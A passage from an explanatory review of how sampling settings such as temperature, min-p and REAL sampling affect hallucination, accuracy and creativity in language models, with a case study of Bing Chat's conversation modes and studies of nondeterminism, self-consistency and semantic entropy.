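where *e* is the predicted entropy for the actual model and *e*<sub>∞</sub> the estimate for the infinite one. *T* sets the overall level of randomness and is separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose *T* is 2 and the actual model's entropy is 2.0 in both cases. If the infinite model's would be 0.5 for the screenwriter, *p* is 0.47. If it would be 1.9 for the new sentence, *p* is 0.95.

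Running a family of models at each step would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained one small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict how entropy falls as model size increases in a given context. The small model can learn that entropy should be low where a specific name comes next and high at the start of a clause, even though it can't store how many screenwriters each film had.

*REAL Sampling* proves that, if the estimates are exact and the most probable tokens are correct, the threshold *p̂* is at most *g*<sup>1/*T*</sup>, where *g* is the ideal threshold that admits every correct token and no false one. At *T* = 1, *p̂* therefore cannot exceed the ideal, but at *T* = 2 an ideal threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.71, which could admit false tokens. The proof also assumes that larger models approach the right probabilities. If many people write that Sydney is Australia's capital,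 an infinitely large model might reproduce that disagreement, and REAL sampling would treat it as legitimate variety.

On FactualityPrompts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, REAL sampling beat top-p sampling on combined scores for factuality and diversity across the whole range of settings. It also helped a model from another family, OPT, even though the small predictor was not retrained. A simpler rule that lowered *p* whenever the probabilities were spread out did much worse, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to matter.

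Results from human raters were less clear. Two crowd workers judged continuations of each of 100 prompts, at settings chosen to give similar diversity. Some comparisons involved *contrastive decoding*, which favours tokens that a large model rates much higher than a small one does. (DoLa, a related method, contrasts the layers of a single model.)

| Comparison | First more factual | Tie | Second more factual |
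|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p | 26% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
| Contrastive against top-p | 31% | 49.5% | 19.5% |
| REAL with contrastive against top-p | 35.5% | 43% | 21.5% |
| REAL with contrastive against contrastive alone | 23.5% | 53.5% | 23% |

REAL sampling led top-p by 52 judgements to 41, a difference that Chang and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant. Adding REAL sampling to contrastive decoding made almost no difference to factuality. Raters did prefer REAL to top-p in overall quality, by 29.5% to 17%. The evidence that it improves both factuality and diversity therefore comes mainly from the automatic scores.

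### Min-p sampling and the dispute over its benefits

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a simpler adaptive rule, *min-p sampling*, for writing at high temperatures. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. In their example, a model describes a rainbow as the result of refraction and dispersion of "light". The probability of that word is 98.3% at a temperature of 1 but 34.4% at a temperature of 3. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off at the higher temperature is 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and the probability of "light" rises to 80.9%. With top-p sampling it is only 38.2%, and "water" can still be chosen. Where the model is less certain, as in the middle of a story, the cut-off is lower and more words remain.

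Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved accuracy and writing quality, especially at high temperatures. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p at a temperature of 3, compared with 0.5% for top-p. But GPQA questions have four options, so 24.6% is about what guessing would achieve. At a temperature of 0.7, the two methods scored almost the same, at 29.2% and 29.0%, so a user could also have avoided top-p's drop in accuracy by choosing a lower temperature.

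Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, disputed the claimed benefits of min-p. The original analysis of human ratings had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without a cut-off. It had also pooled all the settings, including one in which top-p used a poorly chosen *p* of 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons of quality and diversity at the more diverse setting. Min-p was significantly better in five, but with 12 tests some will look significant by luck. After a standard correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test, only min-p's advantage in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

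They also ran nine models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampling method, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. In a repeat with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two of 12 models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where all the methods perform worse.

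Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response. In the revised paper, they thank two of the critics and say that the new study reinforces their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p did better only under conditions where quality and diversity were lower than users could get with other settings.

The dispute is about quality, diversity and problem-solving, and neither paper measured how many false statements the methods produce in open-ended text. Some newer work on sampling has the same focus. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) claims a better balance of quality and diversity, and more varied solutions to GSM8K problems with about the same success rate over several attempts.

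## Bing Chat's Creative, Balanced and Precise modes, and the later removal of user controls

Developers normally set the sampling rules for a language model. But in March 2023, Microsoft gave the public what looked like a similar choice by letting Bing Chat users switch between Creative, Balanced and Precise modes.

Microsoft released Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot) on 7 February 2023 as part of its search engine, Bing. It combined web search with several language technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Microsoft (2023). After some wild early responses, Microsoft restricted the length of answers and the number of replies in a conversation, as Gizmodo's *'Dance, Bing, Dance'* recounts. When the modes arrived, conversations were limited to six turns, though the company promised to raise the limit soon (*Microsoft Offers Conversational Style Options to Bing Generative AI Chatbot*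 (2023)).

### Hallucination as creativity

Mikhail Parakhin, who headed Microsoft's advertising and web services, defended some of the chatbot's inventions in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on 24 February. "Hallucinations = creativity", he wrote. He explained that Bing tries to produce the most probable continuation of a text from all the data it has. The continuation is very often correct, but sometimes people have never written one like it. Developers can clamp down on hallucinations, but he called the result "super-boring", because the chatbot then answers "I don't know" all the time or only reads out the search results, which are sometimes wrong too. He thought the chatbot still needed the right tone and shouldn't sound so confident in those situations.

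The losses he describes are declining to answer and relying strictly on sources. Lowering the temperature does not necessarily cause either. By his account, it also would not reliably prevent hallucinations, because the most probable continuation can itself be made up.

His equation also fits some requests better than others. A poem needs original lines, but an invented election date is useless even though it is new. A less confident tone would leave the wrong date in the answer but warn the user not to rely on it, much as R-Tuning does by adding "I am unsure". The warning is useful only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

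### What each mode promised

By 1 March, 90% of users had the tone selector, and Parakhin expected the rest to get it that day. He preferred Creative himself but called Precise "much more factual", as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft: Bing Chat tone selectors now available to 90% of users* reports. He also said that the chatbot's new version would refuse far fewer requests and hallucinate less. That claim fits poorly with the trade-off he had described a few days earlier, though a better model could do both.

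Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) sets Microsoft's on-screen descriptions beside Parakhin's own:

| Mode | Microsoft's description | Parakhin's description |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Factual and concise, with priority for accuracy and relevance | Most factual, with as little conjecture as possible |
| Balanced | Reasonable and coherent, between accuracy and creativity | Best for common tasks such as search, and fastest |
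| Creative | Original and imaginative, meant to surprise and entertain | For new content, with longer, more expressive and slower output |

Gizmodo's reporter found that the modes differed mainly in length and in whether the chatbot offered opinions. When asked for an opinion on bears, Precise gave a disclaimer that it had none, then a few facts. Balanced called bears fascinating. Creative did the same and added more facts, including some about the Chicago Bears football team. The modes did not always behave as their names suggested. When the reporter asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Creative produced only an outline, while Precise produced a short essay.

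### How the modes worked

Parakhin had earlier linked temperature with creativity, and some outside observers concluded that the modes were little more than three temperature settings. Others suspected that the modes gave the model different instructions, or used a hidden step in which the program wrote several drafts and picked one. When a user asked Parakhin about this on 1 March, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." (OnMSFT). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model on people's preferences after pretraining.

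If that is right, switching modes changed the model's probabilities and perhaps also how the program sampled from them. The modes may also have used different underlying models. The Decoder reports that Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, which implies that at least one other mode did not, but later researchers described all three as sharing one model.

Microsoft did not publish the modes' temperatures, instructions or rules for choosing a model. It is also unclear whether the modes used search results differently. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't isolate the effect of randomness.

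### The same questions in all three modes

Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, tested the modes on Japan's 2023 licensing exam for registered dietitians. They removed 12 questions with figures or graphs and entered each of the remaining 188 multiple-choice questions in a separate session. The exam's pass mark is normally 60%. They also tested the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5.

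Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, asked each Bing Chat mode whether each of 30 dietary supplements was effective against each of six conditions, such as cancer and constipation. They put these 180 questions to each mode once, in Japanese, between July and September 2023. Two physicians classed each answer as "effective", "uncertain" or "ineffective", and the researchers compared these classifications with the physicians' own reading of the evidence.

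| Measure | Precise | Balanced | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian exam, correct answers | 66.2% | 43.3% | 61.4% |
| Dietitian exam, variation between repeated answers | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Dietitian exam, average response time | 55.8 s | 23.2 s | 71.0 s |
| Supplements, correct answers | 31.7% | 31.7% | 36.1% |
| Supplements, answers that claimed an effect | 45.0% | 47.8% | 29.4% |

Precise scored highest on the exam, 4.8 percentage points above Creative, but the standard error of its score was 8.6 points. The exam is therefore not good evidence that Precise was more accurate than Creative. Both scored well above Balanced, which did about as well as ChatGPT (42.8%).

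If the modes had differed only in randomness, and randomness lowered accuracy, Balanced should have scored between the other two. A weaker model producing many of Balanced's answers would better explain its low score and help explain its speed. Changing the temperature takes almost no computing time, so it can't explain why Precise took more than twice as long as Balanced.

Nagamori and colleagues also asked each mode 30 of the questions ten times. They measured how much the answers varied using entropy in bits, which is 0 if all ten answers agree, 1 if they split evenly between two options, and 2.32 if they spread evenly over all five. A mode with a very low temperature should score close to 0. Precise scored 0.84, slightly above Creative, though the difference could be due to chance. By the paper's count, Precise was right in all ten sessions on only about 10% of the questions.

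The researchers concluded that the temperature in every mode was probably too high for use in teaching. That is plausible, but the variation could also come from search results, which can change between sessions and give the model different text to answer from. Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. ChatGPT's answers were about as consistent as Creative's (0.68), but far fewer were correct.

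On supplements, the three modes differed in accuracy by no more than chance could easily produce. All three were right about a third of the time, as random guessing among the three labels would be.

The two modes differed much more in the kinds of error they made. The physicians judged only three of the 180 combinations effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Precise claimed an effect in 81 answers, so at least 78 of those claims were unsupported. Creative claimed an effect in 53, so at least 50 were unsupported. Creative called the evidence uncertain in 47.2% of answers, compared with 30.6% for Precise. The overall score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts "uncertain" and "effective" as equally wrong when the evidence points to no effect. For someone deciding whether to buy a supplement, a false claim of effectiveness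 is the worse error, and Precise, the mode marketed as factual, made it more often.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Creative mode ran at a higher temperature, which let the model avoid repeating common but false claims. They did not control the temperature, so this remains a hypothesis. Creative mode's training or instructions could also have made its answers more cautious.

The web sources may also explain the poor results in all modes. Of the 3,081 links in the answers, 72.7% led to unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated pages about health. An answer that repeated such a page accurately could still be false. About 10% of the answers also cited at least one source that did not support the claim attached to it.

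There is some evidence of the reluctance to answer that Parakhin had predicted. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* found that Precise tended not to commit to one of the options in a test of social judgement. However, Precise was more willing than Creative to make definite claims about supplements, so it was not cautious in general.

### Most people used the default

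Few users chose Precise, the mode that promised the most accuracy. In November 2023 Parakhin estimated that 60–70% used Balanced, which he called the fastest mode and the default, and that about 15% each used Creative and Precise (Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023)). On 25 September he had announced a "pretty big update" to Precise that added no features but gave better answers (post reproduced in TechRadar's *Some users will find Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot is suddenly a lot more helpful*). The mode still used GPT-4 (Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft: Bing Chat Precise Mode Now Better* (2023)), so Microsoft must have changed something in the system around the model. Liu and colleagues had collected most or all of their answers before the update finished rolling out, so Precise might have done better afterwards.

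For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat about that autumn's elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. They ran 867 different prompts, many of them repeatedly, and collected 5,759 exchanges, all in Balanced mode, the default. A third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. Bing Chat made these errors even though it also gave evasive answers 40% of the time, often to simple questions about who was standing.

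The Decoder describes twelve answers about the largest Swiss parties. All twelve listed the CVP instead of its successor, Die Mitte, and eight also named the BDP, which no longer existed. Lower randomness is unlikely to correct an error that appears in every answer.

After seeing early results, Microsoft recommended Precise for sensitive topics. AlgorithmWatch's *New research* also quotes Microsoft as saying that it had improved accuracy by drawing answers from the top search results. But Balanced remained the default, and a new sample a month later showed little improvement. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics did not run the same prompts in Precise, so it is unknown how many of the errors that mode would have prevented.

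### Why Microsoft withdrew the choice

The modes disappeared gradually during 2024. A user of Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser reported on 19 May that only Balanced was left (*Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"?*, 2024), and others noticed the change in July. Microsoft's reason is known only second-hand, from a user who quoted a 25 July reply from Microsoft support in *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options* (2024), a discussion on the company's community forum. According to the quoted reply, Microsoft wanted to spare users the "cognitive overhead of model selection" and have Copilot choose the right model for each conversation.

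The phrase "model selection" supports Parakhin's statement that the modes involved different models. The reply did not mention accuracy, and it does not suggest that Microsoft had found Precise to be no more truthful than the other modes. Most people already used the default, so the company may have seen little reason to keep a switch that needed explaining. Some users missed it, and Windows Central quotes one who listed its loss among the faults of a later redesign.

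Without the switch, Copilot users could still ask for a careful answer in their prompts, but that may have little effect, as in Gong and colleagues' test on biographies. Nagamori and colleagues recommend that schools use a programming interface, where they can set the temperature close to zero. This works only with models whose developers let users change the temperature, and such a low setting would also make the model repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

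## Does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

Guides to using language models often recommend a low temperature for factual work, as Nagamori and colleagues do for teaching. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, observe that such guides rarely cite evidence. In theory, the advice works if the model's most probable answer is usually right.

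Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one token each. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the leading wrong answer 0.4 and another wrong answer 0.1. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 0.4, the leading wrong answer 0.5 and another wrong answer 0.1. At *T* = 1, the model will on average get 35 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 right, for a total of 47. At *T* = 0, it gets all 70 right and all 30 wrong.

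| Temperature | Right out of the 70 | Right out of the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| 1 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Lowering the temperature to *T* = 0 removes errors where the model picks a wrong answer although the right one is more probable. But if a wrong answer is the most probable, the model then gives it every time. A user who asks one of the 30 questions three times has a 78% chance of seeing the right answer at least once at *T* = 1, and no chance at *T* = 0.

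If the right answer is the model's most probable answer on a share *s* of the questions, accuracy is *s* at *T* = 0 and 0.5*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) at *T* = 1. *T* = 0 is therefore more accurate only when *s* is above about 0.44. On a harder set of questions, where the right answer is the most probable one on only 30 out of 100, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would reduce accuracy from 43% to 30%.

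The size of the effect also depends on how much more probable the leading answer is than the others. If the model gave its leading answer a probability of 0.98 on every question and the other two 0.01 each, it would get about 69 of the original 100 right at *T* = 1 and 70 at *T* = 0, a difference few tests could detect.

### Exams and other short answers

Renze and Guven built a multiple-choice exam from ten existing sets of questions, in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on a 100-question version at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. The models answered each question ten times at each temperature, reasoning step by step before choosing an option. GPT-3.5 was also tested on a 1,000-question version.

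Temperature had no statistically significant effect on any model's overall accuracy. On the larger exam the *p*-value was 0.403, which means that if temperature made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. Above a temperature of 1, however, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

The result doesn't rule out a small effect. Most of the models did slightly worse as the temperature rose. The researchers also used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions. The questions were the same at every temperature, so a test that compared each question's scores across temperatures would have been better at detecting small, steady changes.

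Scores on individual questions changed with temperature. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, while from 0.1 upwards its results were more mixed. These changes were statistically significant in two subjects, analytical reasoning for law and school mathematics, but the average over all questions stayed about the same because gains on some questions roughly cancelled losses on others. Renze and Guven still recommend a temperature of zero for solving problems, because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

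Tests on specialised questions have mostly had similar results. *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* asked models whether certain proteins switch particular genes on or off. The models did about as well at temperature zero as at their default settings, and slightly worse on some types of protein-gene pair:

| Model and type of pair | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
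|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bidirectional | 47.2 ± 1.0% | 46.6 ± 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, bidirectional | 45.2 ± 1.3% | 44.5 ± 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, self-regulated | 32.3 ± 7.0% | 26.7 ± 0% |

In each row the results became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Gemini's score did not vary at temperature zero, but it was almost six points lower than at the higher temperature.

*Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* tested how well a newer model, GPT-5, could tell harmful from harmless skin lesions in photographs. Its accuracy was 70.4% at temperature zero and almost the same at 1. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* used models to correct transcripts of nurses' speech. Temperature made little difference for GPT-4.1 or four Claude models, and GPT-4o did better at 0.6 than at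 zero, but by too little to matter much in practice.

Unlike the previous tests, *MedVH* was designed to provoke hallucinations about medical images. In one of its tasks, the accuracy of a GPT-4 model that accepts images barely changed with temperature. *MedVH* concludes that other factors matter more than temperature.

### Diagnoses in four emergency cases

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a much clearer benefit from a low temperature. They took four cases from a training course for emergency doctors and asked GPT-4o for three possible diagnoses, most likely first. They submitted each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, with and without physical examination findings, for a total of 10,000 answers.

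When given the examination findings, GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. The effect varied greatly between cases. Accuracy on an infection of the bile ducts fell from 100% to 70.4%, whereas GPT-4o recognised carbon monoxide poisoning every time at every temperature. This difference fits the 100-question example if the model gave the correct diagnosis a much higher probability than the alternatives for the poisoning, but only a moderately higher one for the infection.

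Asking so many times gives precise figures for these four patients only. At temperature zero, the model tends to get a case right every time or wrong every time, and GPT-4o's most probable diagnosis happened to be correct in all four. If it had been wrong in one, accuracy at temperature zero would have been about 75%, and a higher temperature might have helped with that patient. The study, which Jarrett and colleagues call a pilot, shows that randomness can make the model miss a diagnosis it would otherwise get right, but it would take hundreds of cases to show how often a low temperature helps overall.

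### Small models and high temperatures

Smaller models are more sensitive to temperature. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models with 1 billion to 71 billion parameters at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They asked each question three times, with top-p sampling at 0.9 throughout. Besides creative writing, they tested the five abilities below. For each group of models, the table gives the largest relative change in any one model's score across the temperatures.

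| Ability | Small models (1–4 billion) | Medium models (6–13 billion) | Large models (40–80 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about causes | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Summarisation | 154% | 89% | 4% |

Much of the decline in performance occurred at temperatures above 1. The models followed instructions about equally well at any temperature up to 1, but their scores dropped abruptly between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. Translation was best at temperatures close to zero. On causal reasoning, medium and large models did slightly better at 1.3 than at lower temperatures.

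Li and colleagues also built a program that picks a temperature to suit each prompt. It raised the average score of a model with 1 billion parameters on three language tests from 25.2% at a temperature of 1 to 49.4%. Much of the gain came from a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where the score rose from 19.6% to 50.0%, about what guessing yes or no would score. At a temperature of 1, the model had probably often failed to give a usable answer. The program raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model by about one point and made no difference to a larger one.

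Li and colleagues did not test recall of facts. Their score for summaries, for instance, measures overlap with an expert's summary, so it could penalize different wording and miss a false name. The experiment shows when randomness makes a model less competent, which is only indirect evidence of how often it makes things up.

### Repetition and invention in lists

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (*From Loops to Oops*, 2024) counted false statements directly. They wrote 95 common-knowledge questions, each with several short answers, and prompted models to list 25 answers although no question had more than 15. One prompt began a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five colours. A model that has run out of correct answers can repeat itself, invent more or stop the list.

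Under greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, mostly listed correct answers first, then false ones, then repetitions. When the researchers raised the temperature and had it write five lists per question, the lists contained fewer repetitions, more false answers and fewer correct ones. The pattern was the same with top-p sampling and with other models.

Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling skips correct answers in which the model has little confidence. If the correct next answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always includes it, while sampling at *T* = 1 leaves it out almost half the time. Over ten such answers, greedy decoding would list all ten, and sampling would list about five and replace the rest with something else.

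Part of the rise in false answers comes from how the researchers counted. They labelled an answer correct or false only the first time it appeared, and counted it as a repetition after that. A greedy list that names one wrong colour 20 times therefore counts as one false answer and 19 repetitions, while a sampled list of 20 different wrong colours counts as 20 false answers. The distinction still matters, because a reader will notice at once that a list is repeating itself but may believe a varied one.

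When Ivgi and colleagues told chat models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the models gave more false answers than they had without that instruction.

### Why the tests disagree

The form of the answer explains much of the difference between these results. An exam question has only a few options, and a model that reasons first can word its reasoning in many ways and still choose the same one, so randomness affects the wording more than the choice. Randomness has more chances to introduce errors in open-ended text, because the model samples each name and date, and any mistake stays in the text it continues from. This fits the large advantage of greedy decoding in Lee and colleagues' test of open-ended text.

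Small gains in accuracy also add up over a long answer. If a model gets each item in a list right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a list of *n* items has no errors is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten items, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the chance of an error-free list from 35% to 60%. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, use this formula but warn that real errors aren't independent, because one wrong assumption early in an answer can cause errors in everything that depends on it.

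Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 rarely changed exam results, but raising it much further made every kind of model worse at most tasks. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 may therefore bring a big improvement that lowering it from 0.5 to 0 will not.

None of these settings should help much with facts that the model has learned wrongly or not at all. Freeman and colleagues, who work for the air-conditioning manufacturer Trane Technologies, left temperature out of their list of remedies for this reason. They compared five ways of improving GPT-5's answers to industrial requests, using GPT-5 itself as the judge. Adding structured data about the equipment to the prompt produced a better answer than the plain prompt in all 100 runs. Repeating the request until two consecutive answers closely agreed produced a better answer than the first one in 75 of 100 runs. The comparison is only rough, because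 the five methods covered four different tasks and a model may favour its own work, but it suggests that missing information was a bigger problem for them than unstable answers.

### Different answers at temperature zero

In the emergency cases, GPT-4o named an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per patient at temperature zero. Each answer could list only three, so its answers for the same patient must have varied, which should be impossible if the program always takes the most probable token. Several companies don't guarantee identical answers at this setting, according to *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which therefore used a temperature of 0.1. In 1,536 pairs of answers from eight models, diagnoses at 0.1 and at zero agreed 97.5% of the time.

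Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, explains where the variation comes from. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

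The same question can produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. That size affects how the software splits up the sums and in what order it adds them. Many engineers had blamed the differences on chips that run thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause, because the calculations a language model needs give the same result every time if the whole workload is the same.

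These differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the texts describe Feynman's birthplace, 992 had "Queens, New York" and the other eight had "New York City".

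The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Both birthplaces given for Feynman are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the repair did not make this part of the text more accurate. The repair would reproduce a false birthplace just as consistently. Identical outputs are useful for other reasons, such as helping researchers repeat experiments and engineers trace faults.

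### Taking a vote

Randomness can also make answers more accurate if a program compares several answers to the same problem. In a method called *self-consistency*, a model works through a problem several times at a temperature above zero, and the program returns the most common final answer. Freeman and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues as showing that this method improves accuracy on tests of reasoning.

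Voting would not beat greedy decoding in the 100-question example. With enough draws, the most common answer is the most probable one, so voting gets the same 70 questions right. Voting can do better when the model reasons before answering, because greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, and the most probable first step may not lead to the most probable final answer.

Suppose a model can begin a problem in six ways. One has a probability of 0.3 and leads to the wrong answer, 12. The other five have a probability of 0.14 each. Four of these lead to the right answer, 15, and the fifth leads to another wrong answer, 20.

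| Final answer | Ways of reaching it | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (right) | 4 | 0.56 |
| 12 (wrong) | 1 | 0.30 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | 0.14 |

Greedy decoding always follows the first line of reasoning and always gets the wrong answer. A single random attempt is right 56% of the time, and a vote among 25 attempts is right more than 90% of the time. At temperature zero, all 25 attempts would follow the same reasoning, so voting would not change the answer.

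The gain requires 25 times as much computing. The method also works only with answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Freeman and colleagues could not apply a majority vote directly to project plans because no two plans have the same wording.

### Using disagreement to detect invention

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with that problem by grouping answers by meaning. The model answers the same question ten times. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is 0 however much the wording varies. If six give one meaning and four another, it is 0.67 in natural logarithms.

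High semantic entropy suggests that the model is guessing. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 what a protein called STARD10 does, its answers included controlling cell division, fat metabolism and another set of proteins. The reference answer is that STARD10 transports fats. A program that detects such varied answers can warn the user, decline to answer or look the question up.

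The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as less certain 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 69% for entropy based on wording and 70% for asking the model how likely its answer was to be true. Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. For a question about when a television service began, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so wrongly indicated that the model was guessing.

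Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of that person's life. For 21 biographies by GPT-4, a program split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

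The method works only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. In the 100-question example, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on every question, so the entropy is always the same and a program could not use it to tell the 30 from the 70. The method also misses errors that a model makes every time. All twelve of Bing Chat's answers about the largest Swiss parties listed a party that had already been replaced, so their semantic entropy on that point would be zero.

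## Does lower randomness make writing less creative?

A user who wants new ideas may not want the most accurate setting. In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a professor in New Delhi who works on computer-generated recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about chatbots that invent ingredients. Altman expected the problem to shrink greatly within about two years. He added that "there's a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy" and that a model would need to learn which one a user wants (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations'*). Parakhin had gone further a few months earlier, when he defended Bing Chat by equating hallucination with creativity.

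In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown objects to a stronger remark, which he attributes to Altman, that hallucinations are a good thing. Bown, who studies creative uses of computers, describes creative work as a search in which people generate ideas and then evaluate them. They can imagine freely without mistaking their ideas for facts. When Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a real paper, it added the title of a different paper on a related subject. The combination was new but useless as a citation. He also mentions a supermarket's recipe app that suggested a drink that would produce chlorine gas.

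*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that there is a general trade-off between originality and accuracy. To write something original, a model has to give some probability to text it has never seen, and this also lets it produce plausible falsehoods. The argument explains why a program that generates ideas will also generate errors, but it doesn't rule out having a person or a second program discard the errors afterwards, which is the step Bown finds missing.

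Experiments can test whether more randomness makes writing more creative, and whether reducing hallucination makes it less creative. Lee and colleagues found that factual-nucleus sampling reduced diversity, but they counted distinct word sequences and did not judge the quality of the text, so their result doesn't answer either question.

### Temperature and stories

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures, from just above 0 to 2. They limited the model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step, because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly at high temperatures.

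They used the story from greedy decoding as a standard and collected 31 others. Each of 36 participants, most of whom had little experience of writing or reviewing stories, read the standard story and rated five of the others from 1 to 5. The researchers did not ask how creative the stories were. They asked about four qualities that they consider necessary for creativity:

| Quality | What participants judged | Average rating | Change per unit of temperature |
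|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How much the story differs from the standard one | 3.12 | +0.31 |
| Typicality | How far it has the same form as the standard one | 3.20 | −0.10 |
| Cohesion | How well its sentences, characters and events fit together | 3.69 | −0.18 |
| Coherence | How hard it is to follow (a high score is bad) | 2.13 | +0.24 |

Only the changes in novelty and coherence were statistically significant. From temperature 0 to 2, they amount to about 0.6 of a point more novelty and half a point more difficulty. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with coherence moderate, but they base those labels on a measure that includes differences between participants, and the two slopes are similar. Participants also agreed less about novelty than about any other quality.

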